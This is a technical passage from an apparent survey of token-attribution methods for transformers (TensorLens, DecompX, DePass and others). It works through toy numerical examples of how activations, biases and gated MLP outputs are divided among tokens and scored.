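Adding the existing state, $(0,1)$, gives $(1.5,1.5)$, of which $(1.5,0)$ comes from token 1 and $(0,1.5)$ from token 2. The neuron computes $1.5-0.75=0.75$. This is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and has slope 1. The neuron adds $(0,0.75)$, and the new state is $(1.5,2.25)$.

We split the neuron's output by applying its reading vector to each part separately. This gives $1.5$ for token 1 and $-0.75$ for token 2. With the shared slope of 1, these become $(0,1.5)$ and $(0,-0.75)$, which add up to the neuron's true output. Applying ReLU to each part separately would give $1.5$ and $0$, which add up to twice the true output.

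The full accounting at position 2 looks like this:

| | From token 1 | From token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Attention head | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| MLP | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.75) | (0, 0.75) |
| Sum | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0.75) | (1.5, 2.25) |

The right-hand column gives the sum over component outputs, which direct logit attribution uses and Chen and colleagues write out for every layer. The bottom row gives the sum over tokens. Both add up to the same state, and the cells show how the two sums are related.

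Neither contribution resembles the attention weights. Token 1's initial contribution to the second coordinate was zero, but it supplies two thirds of the final value because the neuron converts the first coordinate into the second. Token 2 initially contributed 1.5 to the second coordinate, but the neuron removed half of that because it has a negative weight on that coordinate.

We have to decompose the state at every position by input token, even at positions whose output we don't need to explain. Position 1 ends the layer with the state $(3,3)$, all of it from token 1. A second-layer head at position 2 could attend to position 1 and use that state, so we need to know which tokens it came from.

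### The whole model as one tensor

In January 2026, Atad and colleagues described the same frozen computation using a method called TensorLens. It combines all the layers into a single linear operator and then applies that operator to the embeddings, rather than following vectors through the layers.

Stack the $n$ states of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Each column is a channel, that is, one coordinate of the state at every position. Attention mixes rows and the MLP mixes columns, which is why rollout's $n\times n$ matrices lose information. A general linear map from $X$ to a new matrix of the same shape needs one coefficient for every combination of output position, output channel, input position and input channel:

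$$X^L_{ic}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{c'=1}^{d}\mathcal{T}_{ic,jc'}\,X^0_{jc'}+B_{ic}.$$

$\mathcal{T}$ has four indices, so it is a fourth-order tensor. Elhage and colleagues used such tensors for two-layer attention-only models. Atad and colleagues extended the approach to models with normalizations, MLPs and any number of layers.

For a single head, the coefficients are easy to read off. Written out by coordinates and with normalization set aside, the head computes

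$$o_{ic}=\sum_{j}\sum_{c'}a_{ij}\,(W_{OV})_{cc'}\,X_{jc'} ,$$

so its coefficient is $a_{ij}(W_{OV})_{cc'}$, a factor for the positions times a factor for the channels. The Kronecker product, with the symbol $\otimes$, arranges all such products in one large matrix. $W\otimes A$ consists of $d\times d$ blocks, and the block in row $c$ and column $c'$ is the matrix $A$ multiplied by the number $W_{cc'}$. To apply it, one strings the columns of $X$ together into a single vector of length $nd$, written $\operatorname{vec}(X)$. The general rule is

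$$\operatorname{vec}(PXQ)=(Q^{\top}\otimes P)\operatorname{vec}(X).$$

A head turns $X$ into $A^hX(W_{OV}^h)^{\top}$, where $A^h$ holds its attention weights. Setting $P=A^h$ and $Q=(W_{OV}^h)^{\top}$ and adding up the heads gives the attention operator

$$\mathcal{A}=\sum_h W_{OV}^h\otimes A^h .$$

With one head, a position matrix and a channel matrix would be enough to store this. When several heads have different weights and maps, their sum usually doesn't factor into one such pair, so even the attention sublayer alone needs four indices.

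Normalization subtracts the mean within each row, multiplies the channels by $\gamma$ and divides row $i$ by its recorded $\sigma_i$. The channel operations act from the right and the scales from the left:

$$\mathcal{N}=\Big[\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\big(I_d-\tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\big)\Big]\otimes\operatorname{diag}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_1},\dots,\frac{1}{\sigma_n}\Big).$$

The MLP's two weight matrices treat all positions alike, so each forms a Kronecker product with the identity $I_n$. Between them stands a diagonal matrix $\Theta$ that holds the slope of every neuron at every position:

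$$\mathcal{M}=(W_{\text{out}}\otimes I_n)\,\Theta\,(W_{\text{in}}\otimes I_n).$$

Each residual connection adds the identity matrix to the operator of its sublayer. For a layer that normalizes before each sublayer, we get

$$\mathcal{T}^l=\big(I+\mathcal{M}^l\mathcal{N}_2^l\big)\big(I+\mathcal{A}^l\mathcal{N}_1^l\big).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, for the information that skips both sublayers, passes through attention only, passes through the MLP only, or passes through both. In BERT's arrangement, where normalization comes after each addition, the product is $\mathcal{N}_2^l(I+\mathcal{M}^l)\mathcal{N}_1^l(I+\mathcal{A}^l)$. The operator for the whole model is the product of its layers, with the first layer on the right because it acts first:

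$$\mathcal{T}=\mathcal{T}^L\,\mathcal{T}^{L-1}\cdots\mathcal{T}^1 .$$

This has the same form as rollout, except that each layer's matrix has $n^2d^2$ entries instead of $n^2$.

Each sublayer adds biases, which then pass through every sublayer above it. If $B^l$ is what layer $l$ adds, the total is $B=B^L+\mathcal{T}^L(B^{L-1}+\mathcal{T}^{L-1}(\dots))$. For BERT-style models, the formula for $B^l$ in the appendix of the TensorLens paper by Atad and colleagues appears to contain a misprint. It applies $\mathcal{M}$ to the biases from the attention half of the layer, but it should apply $I+\mathcal{M}$ because the residual connection also carries those biases past the MLP.

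### Slices of the tensor and contribution vectors

Fix an output position $i$ and an input position $j$, and what remains of the tensor is a $d\times d$ matrix $\mathcal{T}_{ij}$, which Atad and colleagues call a slice. Each output state is a sum of slices applied to embeddings:

$$x_i^L=\sum_j\mathcal{T}_{ij}\,x_j^0+B_i .$$

The two-token example has four slices. Attention and the residual connection multiply token 1's vector by $0.75\cdot2=1.5$ on its way to position 2, and multiply token 2's vector by $0.25\cdot2+1=1.5$. The MLP with its residual connection then applies the matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$. So

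$$\mathcal{T}_{21}=\mathcal{T}_{22}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\1.5&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathcal{T}_{11}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathcal{T}_{12}=0 .$$

Applying $\mathcal{T}_{21}$ to $(1,0)$ gives $(1.5,1.5)$, and applying $\mathcal{T}_{22}$ to $(0,1)$ gives $(0,0.75)$. These are the two contribution vectors from the table. The slices for position 2 happen to be the same matrix, so the contributions differ here only because the embeddings differ.

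The match holds in general. Let $E_k$ be the matrix $X^0$ with every row except row $k$ replaced by zeros. These are the starting vectors of the propagation, and they add up to $X^0$. Every step of the propagation then applies a fixed linear map to each token's part, and these maps are the factors $\mathcal{N}$, $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{M}$ and $I$ from which the tensor is built. After the last layer, token $k$'s part is therefore $\mathcal{T}$ applied to $E_k$. Only row $k$ of $E_k$ is nonzero, so the result at position $i$ is

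$$x_{i\leftarrow k}^L=\mathcal{T}_{ik}\,x_k^0 .$$

The argument holds only if both calculations use the same slopes and keep the biases separate from the tokens. TensorLens and DecompX both use the slope of the line through the origin, so they give the same vectors when DecompX doesn't share the biases among the tokens. Oh and Schuler keep the biases separate but use the slope of the tangent, so their vectors match TensorLens's for ReLU models, where the two slopes are equal, but differ for models with smoother activation functions.

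Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, derived the same slices differently. He changed how the software computes derivatives so that it treats the attention weights, the normalization scales and the nonlinear factor in each activation as constants. The derivative of the output with respect to each input token's embedding is then a $d\times d$ matrix. Golden multiplied each embedding by its matrix, summed the results and compared the sum with the real output on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The standard deviation of the error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. These are rounding errors, so the algebra holds on real models. There was no bias term to add, because many open-weight models have no bias vectors.

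The matrices are only valid for the text that produced them. Suppose token 2 in the example had given a weight of 0.25 to token 1 and 0.75 to itself. The state before the MLP would be $(0.5,2.5)$, the neuron would receive $0.5-1.25=-0.75$ and switch off, and $\mathcal{T}_{21}$ would shrink to half the identity matrix. Golden stresses that the reconstruction fails even for nearby inputs. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the embeddings change by some amount $\epsilon$:

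$$\big\lVert\mathcal{T}_X(X+\epsilon)-\mathcal{F}(X+\epsilon)\big\rVert\le\lVert\mathcal{T}_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert+\big\lVert\mathcal{F}(X+\epsilon)-\mathcal{F}(X)\big\rVert .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the real model and $\mathcal{T}_X$ is the operator computed on the original text $X$, with its biases. The bound is true, but it doesn't show that the frozen operator predicts the effect of a change any better than assuming there is no effect, because the error from predicting that the output stays at $\mathcal{F}(X)$ is exactly the second term on the right.

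### Splitting a state into other components

Nothing in the propagation requires the starting vectors to be token embeddings. Any set of vectors that add up to the states at some layer can go through the remaining layers in the same way. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, built their method around this. They write the state at position $i$ and layer $l$ as a sum of $M$ components,

$$x_i^{l}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}x_{i,m}^{l},$$

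and pass all $M$ vectors upward with the attention weights, normalization scales and neuron outputs held at their recorded values. For token attribution, $M$ is the number of tokens and the start is the embedding layer.

To study attention heads, the decomposition starts at one layer and uses one component for each head's output and one for the residual connection, so $M$ is the number of heads plus one. To study neurons, it uses one component for each neuron's output and one for the state that the MLP adds to. The state can also be split by direction. Given a matrix $P$ that projects onto some directions of interest, the two components are $Px_i^l$ and $(I-P)x_i^l$. Hong and colleagues split the layer 15 states of Llama-3.1-8B this way, separating the directions that identify a text's language from the rest, and followed both parts to the output.

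DePass handles the MLP differently from the other methods. It divides each neuron's output among the components by softmax weights, instead of multiplying every part by a common slope. The components still add up to the full state, but their contributions are no longer linear functions of the starting vectors, so no fixed tensor reproduces them. Grouping tokens into words can therefore change the scores. In the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the fragments "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treated the word as a single component from the start, it scored 6.38, and the other words' scores shifted slightly. Under the slope rule, the word's score would equal the sum of its fragments' scores, and the other words' scores would not change.

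As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, the frozen pass tracks what the heads move but doesn't explain why they attend where they do. This limitation applies whatever components one chooses. Extending the decomposition to the attention weights would take a lot of computation, because the dot product of a query and a key with $M$ parts each has $M^2$ terms. For 128 tokens, that is 16,384 terms for each attention score, before softmax mixes the scores together.

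### What the decompositions cost

The tensor and the propagated vectors carry the same token contributions but take up very different amounts of memory. The following figures are for a text of 128 tokens in a model with a width of 768, the size of BERT-base, with four bytes per number:

| Object | Entries | Number of entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden states of one layer | $nd$ | 98,304 | 0.4 MB |
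| Contribution vectors of one layer | $n^2d$ | 12.6 million | 50 MB |
| Tensor slices for one output position | $nd^2$ | 75 million | 302 MB |
| Full tensor | $n^2d^2$ | 9.7 billion | 39 GB |

In a left-to-right model, almost half of the contribution vectors are zero, because a token cannot affect earlier positions. The MLP needs more memory while it runs, because with the usual 3,072 neurons, splitting the neurons' inputs by token produces about 50 million numbers.

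Which of the two middle rows is smaller depends on the length of the text. The total size of the contribution vectors grows with the square of the length, while that of the slices grows in proportion to it, so the two are equal when the text has as many tokens as the model has dimensions. This comparison slightly disfavors the vectors, because they cover every output position and the slices cover only one.

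The differences in computing time are just as large. Propagating contribution vectors amounts to running the frozen model on 128 inputs, each with one token's embedding and zeros everywhere else. That takes up to 128 times the arithmetic of a normal pass, or about half of that if the code skips the zeros. According to Oh and Schuler, it is also slow because standard software has highly optimized routines for ordinary matrix multiplication but not for its decomposed form. However, nothing has to be recomputed for each token assessed, as it would be if one deleted tokens in turn. Using a model with 125 million parameters, Oh and Schuler scored 163 million pairs of a predicted token and a context token from a single collection of texts.

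Building the full tensor by multiplying the layer matrices is impractical for most purposes, because each matrix has 98,304 rows and columns, and one product of two of them takes about 950 trillion multiplications. To reduce the computation, Atad and colleagues describe feeding the frozen model inputs that contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each pass gives the tensor's coefficients for one input coordinate, so the whole tensor takes 98,304 passes, but the GPU never has to hold the full array in memory. In their experiments they computed only the slices for one output position, either the last token or the special token that feeds the classifier. Software that computes derivatives backward from the output can obtain these slices in 768 passes, one for each output coordinate. The scores for a single word's logit take only one backward pass.

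For components other than tokens, the cost depends on their number. Following two subspaces through the model takes about twice the work of a normal pass. Following all 11,008 neurons of an MLP in Llama-2-7B produces 45 million numbers for each position in the text. Hong and colleagues timed this case against ablation, which switches off one neuron at a time and reruns the model:

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Ablation | DePass |
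|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11,008 | 321 s | 7.2 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 235 s | 2.9 s |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 135 s | 2.2 s |

DePass was 44 to 81 times faster. The paper's main text describes its overhead as minimal, but according to an appendix, memory limits force users to group the components and run the groups one after another, so finer analyses take longer.

The papers differ widely in the size of the models they reached:

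| Work | What it computes | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Schuler | Contribution vectors | OPT, 125 million parameters |
| Modarressi and colleagues | Contribution vectors | BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, each with roughly 100 million |
| Atad and colleagues | Slices for one output position | About 1 billion |
| Golden | Slices for one output position | Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
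| Hong and colleagues | Vectors for any components | Llama-2-13B for logits, Llama-3.1-70B for a direction in the hidden states |

Modarressi and colleagues reported that they lacked the resources to evaluate GPT-2 and T5, and Atad and colleagues limited their text experiments to 128 tokens. The studies that scaled up to 70 billion parameters used short prompts. Golden's main example is the seven-word text "The bridge out of Marin is the", and Hong and colleagues used brief factual statements and questions. Longer texts would take much more memory. Llama 3.3 70B has a width of 8,192, so the contribution vectors for a 2,048-token text, the length of OPT's full context window, would come to 34 billion numbers in every layer, or 69 GB at two bytes each.

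## How are neuron outputs and biases divided among tokens?

Contribution vectors can be propagated using any straight line through a neuron's operating point, so one still has to choose a line. Propagation also produces bias terms that belong to no token. Published methods differ in which line they use and how they handle the bias terms. These choices can turn a token's contribution from positive to negative, even though the contributions add up to the same state in every method.

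### Many ways to split one number

Take a single neuron. Let $s_k$ be the part of its input that comes from token $k$, and let $S=\sum_k s_k$ be the whole input, with biases left aside for now. The neuron outputs $g(S)$, and a complete division is any set of numbers with

$$\sum_k c_k=g(S).$$

For $n$ tokens, this is one equation with $n$ unknowns. We can change any solution into a different one by moving some amount from one token to another. If $g$ only multiplied its input by a constant, it would be natural to give each token that constant times its own input. But when $g$ is nonlinear, the effect of one token's input depends on the other tokens' inputs.

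Suppose the neuron uses GELU, the activation function of BERT and GPT-2. GELU multiplies its input $S$ by the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than $S$, so $g(S)=S\,\Phi(S)$. If token A contributes 3 to the input and token B contributes −1, the input is 2 and the output is 1.954.

We could start from an input of zero and add the tokens one at a time. If A comes first, it raises the output to 2.996, and B then lowers it by 1.042. If B comes first, it lowers the output to −0.159, and A then raises it by 2.113. Both divisions are complete, and nothing in the model favors one order, because the neuron receives both inputs as a single sum. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over all orders and gives A 2.55 and B −0.60. Computing it exactly requires the neuron's output for every subset of the tokens, and a text of 128 tokens has $2^{128}$ subsets. The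 decomposition methods use rules that take less computation.

### Tangents, lines through the origin and softmax shares

Oh and Schuler use the tangent to $g$ at the operating point:

$$c_k=g'(S)\,s_k,\qquad \eta=g(S)-g'(S)\,S.$$

At an input of 2, GELU has a slope of 1.085, so A gets 3.26 and B gets −1.09. These add up to 2.17, which is 0.22 more than GELU's actual output. The intercept $\eta$ is therefore −0.22, and it goes into the bias term.

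Modarressi and colleagues and Atad and colleagues draw the line from the origin instead:

$$c_k=\frac{g(S)}{S}\,s_k .$$

The slope is now 0.977, so A gets 2.93, B gets −0.98 and nothing is left over. This is the only slope that works if all tokens must share one slope and their contributions alone must add up to the output. Modarressi and colleagues assume that $g$ passes through the origin and never decreases. GELU violates the second assumption because it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. They ignore the dip because the values there are small. The dip doesn't break the rule, since GELU's slope $g(S)/S$ is $\Phi(S)$, which always lies between 0 and 1.

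Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients. This general attribution method raises all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values and averages the slope along the way. With a baseline of zero, token $k$ gets

$$c_k=s_k\int_0^1 g'(\alpha S)\,d\alpha=s_k\,\frac{g(S)-g(0)}{S}.$$

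Since GELU is zero at zero, this is the origin line again, and the two formulas give identical numbers for the same inputs. Integrated gradients provides a better argument for the origin line than the DecompX paper does, because the line's slope is the average slope between no input and the actual input, while the tangent's slope is taken only at the actual input. But the argument depends on raising all the inputs in proportion. Raising A's input first and then B's also divides the output completely, into the 2.996 and −1.042 from above.

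*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients to a whole attention or MLP sublayer instead of a single neuron. Integrated gradients explains a single number, but a sublayer outputs vectors, so *LIG* first reduces the output to a number with an L2 measure. The resulting scores suit the study of flow within one layer, but they can't replace the vectors that a whole-model decomposition passes to later layers.

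Hong and colleagues give each token a positive share of the output:

$$c_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}\;g(S).$$

A's share is 98.2%, or 1.92, and B gets the remaining 0.04. B's contribution is now small and positive, even though B's input pushed the neuron's output down.

| Rule | Token A (input 3) | Token B (input −1) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 3.26 | −1.09 | −0.22 |
| Line through the origin, or integrated gradients from zero | 2.93 | −0.98 | 0 |
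| Softmax shares | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.55 | −0.60 | 0 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 1.954.

### Where the rules differ most

The tangent and the origin line coincide for ReLU and stay close for GELU at most positive inputs, but they differ widely when an activation function levels off. BERT's classification head uses tanh, which approaches 1 for large inputs. At an input of 3, tanh outputs 0.995, and the origin line divides all of it among the tokens. The tangent is almost flat there, so it assigns 0.03 to the tokens together and 0.97 to the intercept. This split reflects how little the output would change if the tokens changed slightly, but someone who wants to know where the output came from learns very little from it.

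The tangent can also reverse the sign of a token's contribution. GELU has a slope of about −0.08 at an input of −1, so a token that raises the neuron's input there gets a small negative contribution.

Dividing the output is harder when the tokens' contributions cancel. If A contributes 5 to the neuron's input and B contributes −5, the neuron's input and output are both zero. GELU's tangent at zero has a slope of one half, so the tangent method gives A 2.5 and B −2.5. The origin line gives the same result if the software replaces the undefined ratio 0/0 with its limit. Softmax gives both tokens zero because there is no output to share.

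The contributions of 2.5 and −2.5 then pass to later layers as parts of two contribution vectors at the same position. Every later layer applies the same linear maps to both, so they cancel and have no effect on any later head or neuron. They still make both vectors longer, so a score based on length would count them. Both tokens did act on the neuron, though. Without B it would have output 5, while without A its output would still have been practically zero. Neither pair of contributions matches these effects, since the straight lines wrongly indicate that A mattered and softmax doesn't show that B did.

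With ReLU, a tiny change in input can switch such contributions on or off. Inputs of 5 and −4.99 produce an output of 0.01 and contributions of 5 and −4.99. If the second input changes to −5.01, the output and both contributions become zero.

Softmax avoids large cancelling terms, but it gives a share even to a token that supplies nothing to a neuron, because $e^0=1$. If one token activates the neuron by supplying 3 and 99 others supply zero, that token gets only 17% of the output and the others share the rest. As written, the formula also gives shares to tokens that come after the position in question, so an implementation for left-to-right models has to exclude them.

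The shares also depend on scale. Inputs of 3 and −1 get shares of 98% and 2%, but inputs of 0.3 and −0.1, which have the same ratio, get 60% and 40%. Hong and colleagues' formula computes the shares from the parts of the state before normalization, whereas the neuron's output comes from the normalized state. The state's scale can differ a lot before and after normalization.

### A test of softmax against linear shares

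Hong and colleagues describe the softmax rule as heuristic in origin and compare it with two alternatives on Llama-2-7b-chat. The first, linear-norm, subtracts the smallest input from all the inputs and divides by the total. In the GELU example, this would give A the whole output. The second, linear-weighted, divides the output in proportion to each token's input, and from its short description it appears to be the origin line.

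The test used Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Each rule gave a ranking of the tokens by their contribution to the correct answer. The test masked the top tokens and measured how much the answer's probability changed relative to its original value. A second test kept the top tokens and masked the rest.

| Change in the answer's probability | Softmax | Linear-norm | Linear-weighted |
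|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% masked | 80.8% | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| Top 20% masked | 87.1% | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Top 50% masked | 98.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| Only top 10% kept | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Only top 50% kept | 81.6% | 87.7% | 92.3% |
| Only top 90% kept | 43.5% | 54.9% | 71.6% |

A good ranking should give high numbers in the first three rows and low numbers in the last three. Softmax did best in all six, and the gap was widest where few tokens were masked. With the linear rule, masking only the lowest-ranked tenth of the tokens, about one token in such short prompts, removed 71.6% of the model's probability for the right answer (bottom right). The linear rule must often have ranked an important token last, probably because it gives large negative contributions to tokens whose inputs oppose active neurons. Over 32 layers, these could outweigh what the same tokens contribute elsewhere.

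This is good evidence that softmax ranks tokens better in this setting. It is weaker evidence about the division itself, because a rule can rank tokens well while getting the sign of their contributions wrong, as softmax does with B. The comparison also covers only one model and one set of short prompts. Tokens that supply nothing still receive shares, and this problem grows with the length of the text, so short prompts hide it.

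### What the papers mean by "exact"

Oh and Schuler say their exact decomposition needs no approximations, yet they later call the MLP step a "local linear approximation". Both statements are defensible, because the tangent to the activation function is exact at the operating point but only approximate elsewhere, including for an input with a token removed.

The method requires the activation function to be differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for exceptions like the kink in ReLU. This condition guarantees only that the tangent exists, and the total doesn't depend on using the tangent. This hardly mattered in the experiments, which used OPT. OPT's activation function is ReLU, so the tangent passes through the origin and the intercept is zero.

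Modarressi and colleagues call their line an approximation of the activation function and claim only that the parts add up correctly. But they also write that the method gives the "exact positive/negative effect" of each token on each class, which is a stronger claim than their derivation supports. They chose a shared slope for completeness and efficiency, and they concede that giving each token its own slope might capture the activation function more accurately. Atad and colleagues list the same slope among their limitations and say they chose it for simplicity. Hong and colleagues promise each component's "exact contribution", but they compare three rules, which would make no sense if only one contribution were possible. In all four cases, the contributions add up exactly to the total, but the way the total is divided is a convention.

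### Biases

Bias vectors enter a layer through the attention sublayer's value and output maps, the normalizations and both matrices of the MLP. Some are part of a neuron's input, and Kobayashi and colleagues give such a bias its own share of the neuron's output, as they do for any other input. Suppose A now supplies 3, B supplies −1.5 and the bias supplies 0.5, so the neuron's input is again 2. With a slope of 0.977, A gets 2.93, B gets −1.47 and the bias gets 0.49.

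One could also hold the bias constant and apply integrated gradients to the tokens alone. The neuron outputs 0.346 when the tokens' contributions are zero, so the method divides the remaining 1.609 between the tokens, giving 3.22 to A and −1.61 to B. Both versions are complete, and the choice between them depends on whether the bias should count as a contributor or as part of the neuron.

Each method also needs a rule for handling the bias parts afterwards. Oh and Schuler keep them, together with the intercepts, in the separate term $b_i^L$. This term contains everything that the decomposition could not trace to a token's embedding. Replacing a token can still change it, because each layer passes it on using attention weights, normalization scales and slopes that depend on the text.

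Another option is to drop the biases, as Modarressi and colleagues do in a variant called NoBias. If the slopes and scales still come from the real forward pass, the token vectors match those in the separate-term version, but their sum no longer equals the output state, and the token scores no longer add up to the logit. Atad and colleagues leave the biases out of the tensor in their perturbation tests. They put them back when they use the tensor to predict the model's outputs, because omitting them would cause errors in the predictions.

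The main version of DecompX divides each bias vector among the tokens at every step. Let $v_k$ be token $k$'s part just before the model adds the bias vector $b$. The token receives $\omega_k b$, with

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot v_k|}{\sum_m|b\cdot v_m|}.$$

For example, let $v_A=(2,1)$, $v_B=(-1,0)$ and $b=(0.5,0)$. The dot products with $b$ are 1 and −0.5, so A receives two thirds of the bias and B one third. Adding these shares gives $(2.33,1)$ for A and $(-0.83,0)$ for B. Without the absolute values, A's share would be 200% and B's would be −100%.

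Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias should mostly affect token vectors that are long and aligned with it. They rejected using the angle alone because a token whose vector has zero length, such as padding, could then receive some of the bias. They don't derive the rule from anything more basic, and say only that preliminary results favored it. The rule treats a vector pointing against the bias the same as one pointing along it, which fits poorly with the idea of alignment.

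Dividing the biases among the tokens leaves no remainder, but each token's score then includes some of the model's default preference. If a token's own part of a logit is −0.1 and it receives 0.3 from the biases, its score is 0.2, so it counts as evidence for the class instead of against it. The scores are also no longer linear in the embeddings. Two fragments of a word can together receive a different amount of bias than the whole word would, because $|b\cdot(u+v)|$ need not equal $|b\cdot u|+|b\cdot v|$.

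The main argument for including biases in the token vectors is their effect on the scores of special tokens. Modarressi and colleagues report that without biases, tokens such as BERT's separator get disproportionately high scores, and that dividing the biases among the tokens corrects this. Their masking tests never remove special tokens, so they could not detect the problem, and leaving out the biases changed the results of those tests only slightly.

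The cause may lie in how BERT attends to separators. Kobayashi's group had found that separators get large attention weights but have short transformed vectors, which they calculated with the value bias included. A separator's value vector might be $(4,-3)$ before the bias and $(0.1,0)$ after a bias of $(-3.9,3)$, so the model adds almost nothing to the stream. If we drop the bias, or move it to a separate term, the separator is left with a vector of length 5 multiplied by a large attention weight. A separate term keeps the total correct, but the separator and the bias term then get large contributions that mostly cancel.

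Models without bias vectors, such as Llama, have no biases to divide among tokens. The DePass equations contain no biases, so they fit Llama. Hong and colleagues also tested Qwen2 models, which have biases in their query, key and value maps, and the sum must include the value biases.

### Gated MLPs

Most current language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use a gated MLP. It computes two numbers for each neuron, applies the activation function to one of them and multiplies the two:

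$$m_i=W_{\text{out}}\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}\,p_i)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,p_i\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the normalized input to the MLP. A neuron's output is $g(S)\,T$, where $S=\sum_k s_k$ and $T=\sum_k t_k$ are sums over tokens. Dividing the gate $g(S)$ among tokens is no longer enough, because the product contains a term for every pair of tokens. One token may open the gate while another supplies the value it multiplies.

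Let the GELU neuron from before be the gate, with inputs of 3 from A and −1 from B. On the other side, A supplies 0.5 and B supplies 1, so $T=1.5$ and the neuron outputs $1.954\times1.5=2.93$. Here are four ways to divide it:

| Treatment | Token A | Token B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the gate constant and divide $T$ | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Hold $T$ constant and divide the gate by the origin line | 4.40 | −1.47 | 0 |
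| Average of the two | 2.69 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Tangent in both factors | 5.86 | 0.33 | −3.26 |

Holding the gate constant is the simplest method and keeps the frozen forward pass linear, but it makes B the larger contributor and gives A no credit for opening the gate. Dividing the gate among the tokens instead makes B's contribution oppose the output. Averaging the two methods gives each factor half the credit, but the strongest justification for this is symmetry.

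The tangent performs worst because it counts the effect of each factor in full. The tokens together get 6.19, about twice the true output, so the leftover term is −3.26, compared with only −0.22 for the ungated neuron. Oh and Schuler's claim that their decomposition is exact for virtually all contemporary transformers therefore still holds for the total in gated models, but the part that belongs to no token can be larger in magnitude than the neuron's whole output.

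Atad and colleagues and Hong and colleagues give formulas for ungated MLPs, although both groups also tested gated models. Softmax shares can divide any output, gated or not, but one has to choose which inputs determine the shares. In the example, A gets 98% of the output if the shares come from the gate's inputs, but 38% if they come from the inputs on the other side.

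## How does a contribution become a score, and what does the score mean?

Ranking tokens or highlighting them in a text requires reducing each contribution vector to a single number. Several methods do this, and their results can differ even on whether a token supported or opposed the output.

If two tokens, A and B, contribute $(3,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ to an output state and there are no biases, the state is their sum, $(4,0)$.

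### Length and direction

The simplest score is the norm of the contribution vector,

$$s_k=\lVert x_{i\leftarrow k}^L\rVert .$$

The norm measures the length of a token's contribution, whatever its direction. A's contribution has length 3.16 and B's has length 1.41, so A gets 69% of the total and B gets 31%. As within a single layer, norms can't show that contributions oppose each other. Here the norms sum to 4.58, although the state has length 4. Contributions of $(100,0)$ and $(-96,0)$ also sum to $(4,0)$, and their norms would give the two tokens 51% and 49%.

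To take direction into account, one can project each contribution on the output state:

$$s_k=x_i^L\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}^L .$$

This score measures how far the contribution points in the direction of the final state. A gets 12 and B gets 4, or 75% and 25%. The scores add up to 16, the squared length of the state. This follows from replacing one of the two copies of $x_i^L$ in $x_i^L\cdot x_i^L$ with its decomposition:

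$$\lVert x_i^L\rVert^2=x_i^L\cdot\Big(\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^L+b_i^L\Big)=\sum_k x_i^L\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}^L+x_i^L\cdot b_i^L .$$

The projection discards the part of a contribution perpendicular to the state. Without biases, little is lost, because these parts always cancel across tokens. In the example, they are $(0,1)$ for A and $(0,-1)$ for B. A negative score means the token's contribution points away from the final state, which would be longer without it. The contributions $(100,0)$ and $(-96,0)$ score 400 and −384, and the opposite signs show that they oppose each other, which can't be seen from their norms.

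Biases change the token scores as well as the total. Suppose they add $(-3,2)$, which turns the state into $(1,2)$. A now scores 5, B scores −1, and the bias term scores 1. These sum to 5, the squared length of the new state. B's score has changed sign although its contribution vector is the same, because the biases changed the direction of the state we compare it with. Putting the biases in a separate term keeps the sum correct but doesn't remove this effect.

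### Projection on a word

To explain why the model favored a particular word $w$, one projects on the direction $d_w$, which includes the final normalization:

$$s_{k,w}=d_w\cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}^L .$$

This is the amount that token $k$'s contribution adds to the word's logit. If $d_w=(0,1)$, A adds 1 and B subtracts 1, so the logit is zero. The same two vectors have now produced four different verdicts, including that of ALTI's distance rule, which gives B nothing because its vector is as far from the output state as the origin is:

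| Score | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3.16 (69%) | 1.41 (31%) | 4.58 |
| Projection on the output state | 12 (75%) | 4 (25%) | 16, the squared length of the state |
| ALTI's L1-distance rule | 100% | 0% | 100%, by construction |
| Projection on $(0,1)$ | +1 | −1 | 0, the logit |

These results are consistent. B lengthened the state and lowered this word's logit by as much as A raised it. But someone who wants to know why the model did or didn't predict the word should use the last row, because most of what A and B contributed to the state has no effect on that logit.

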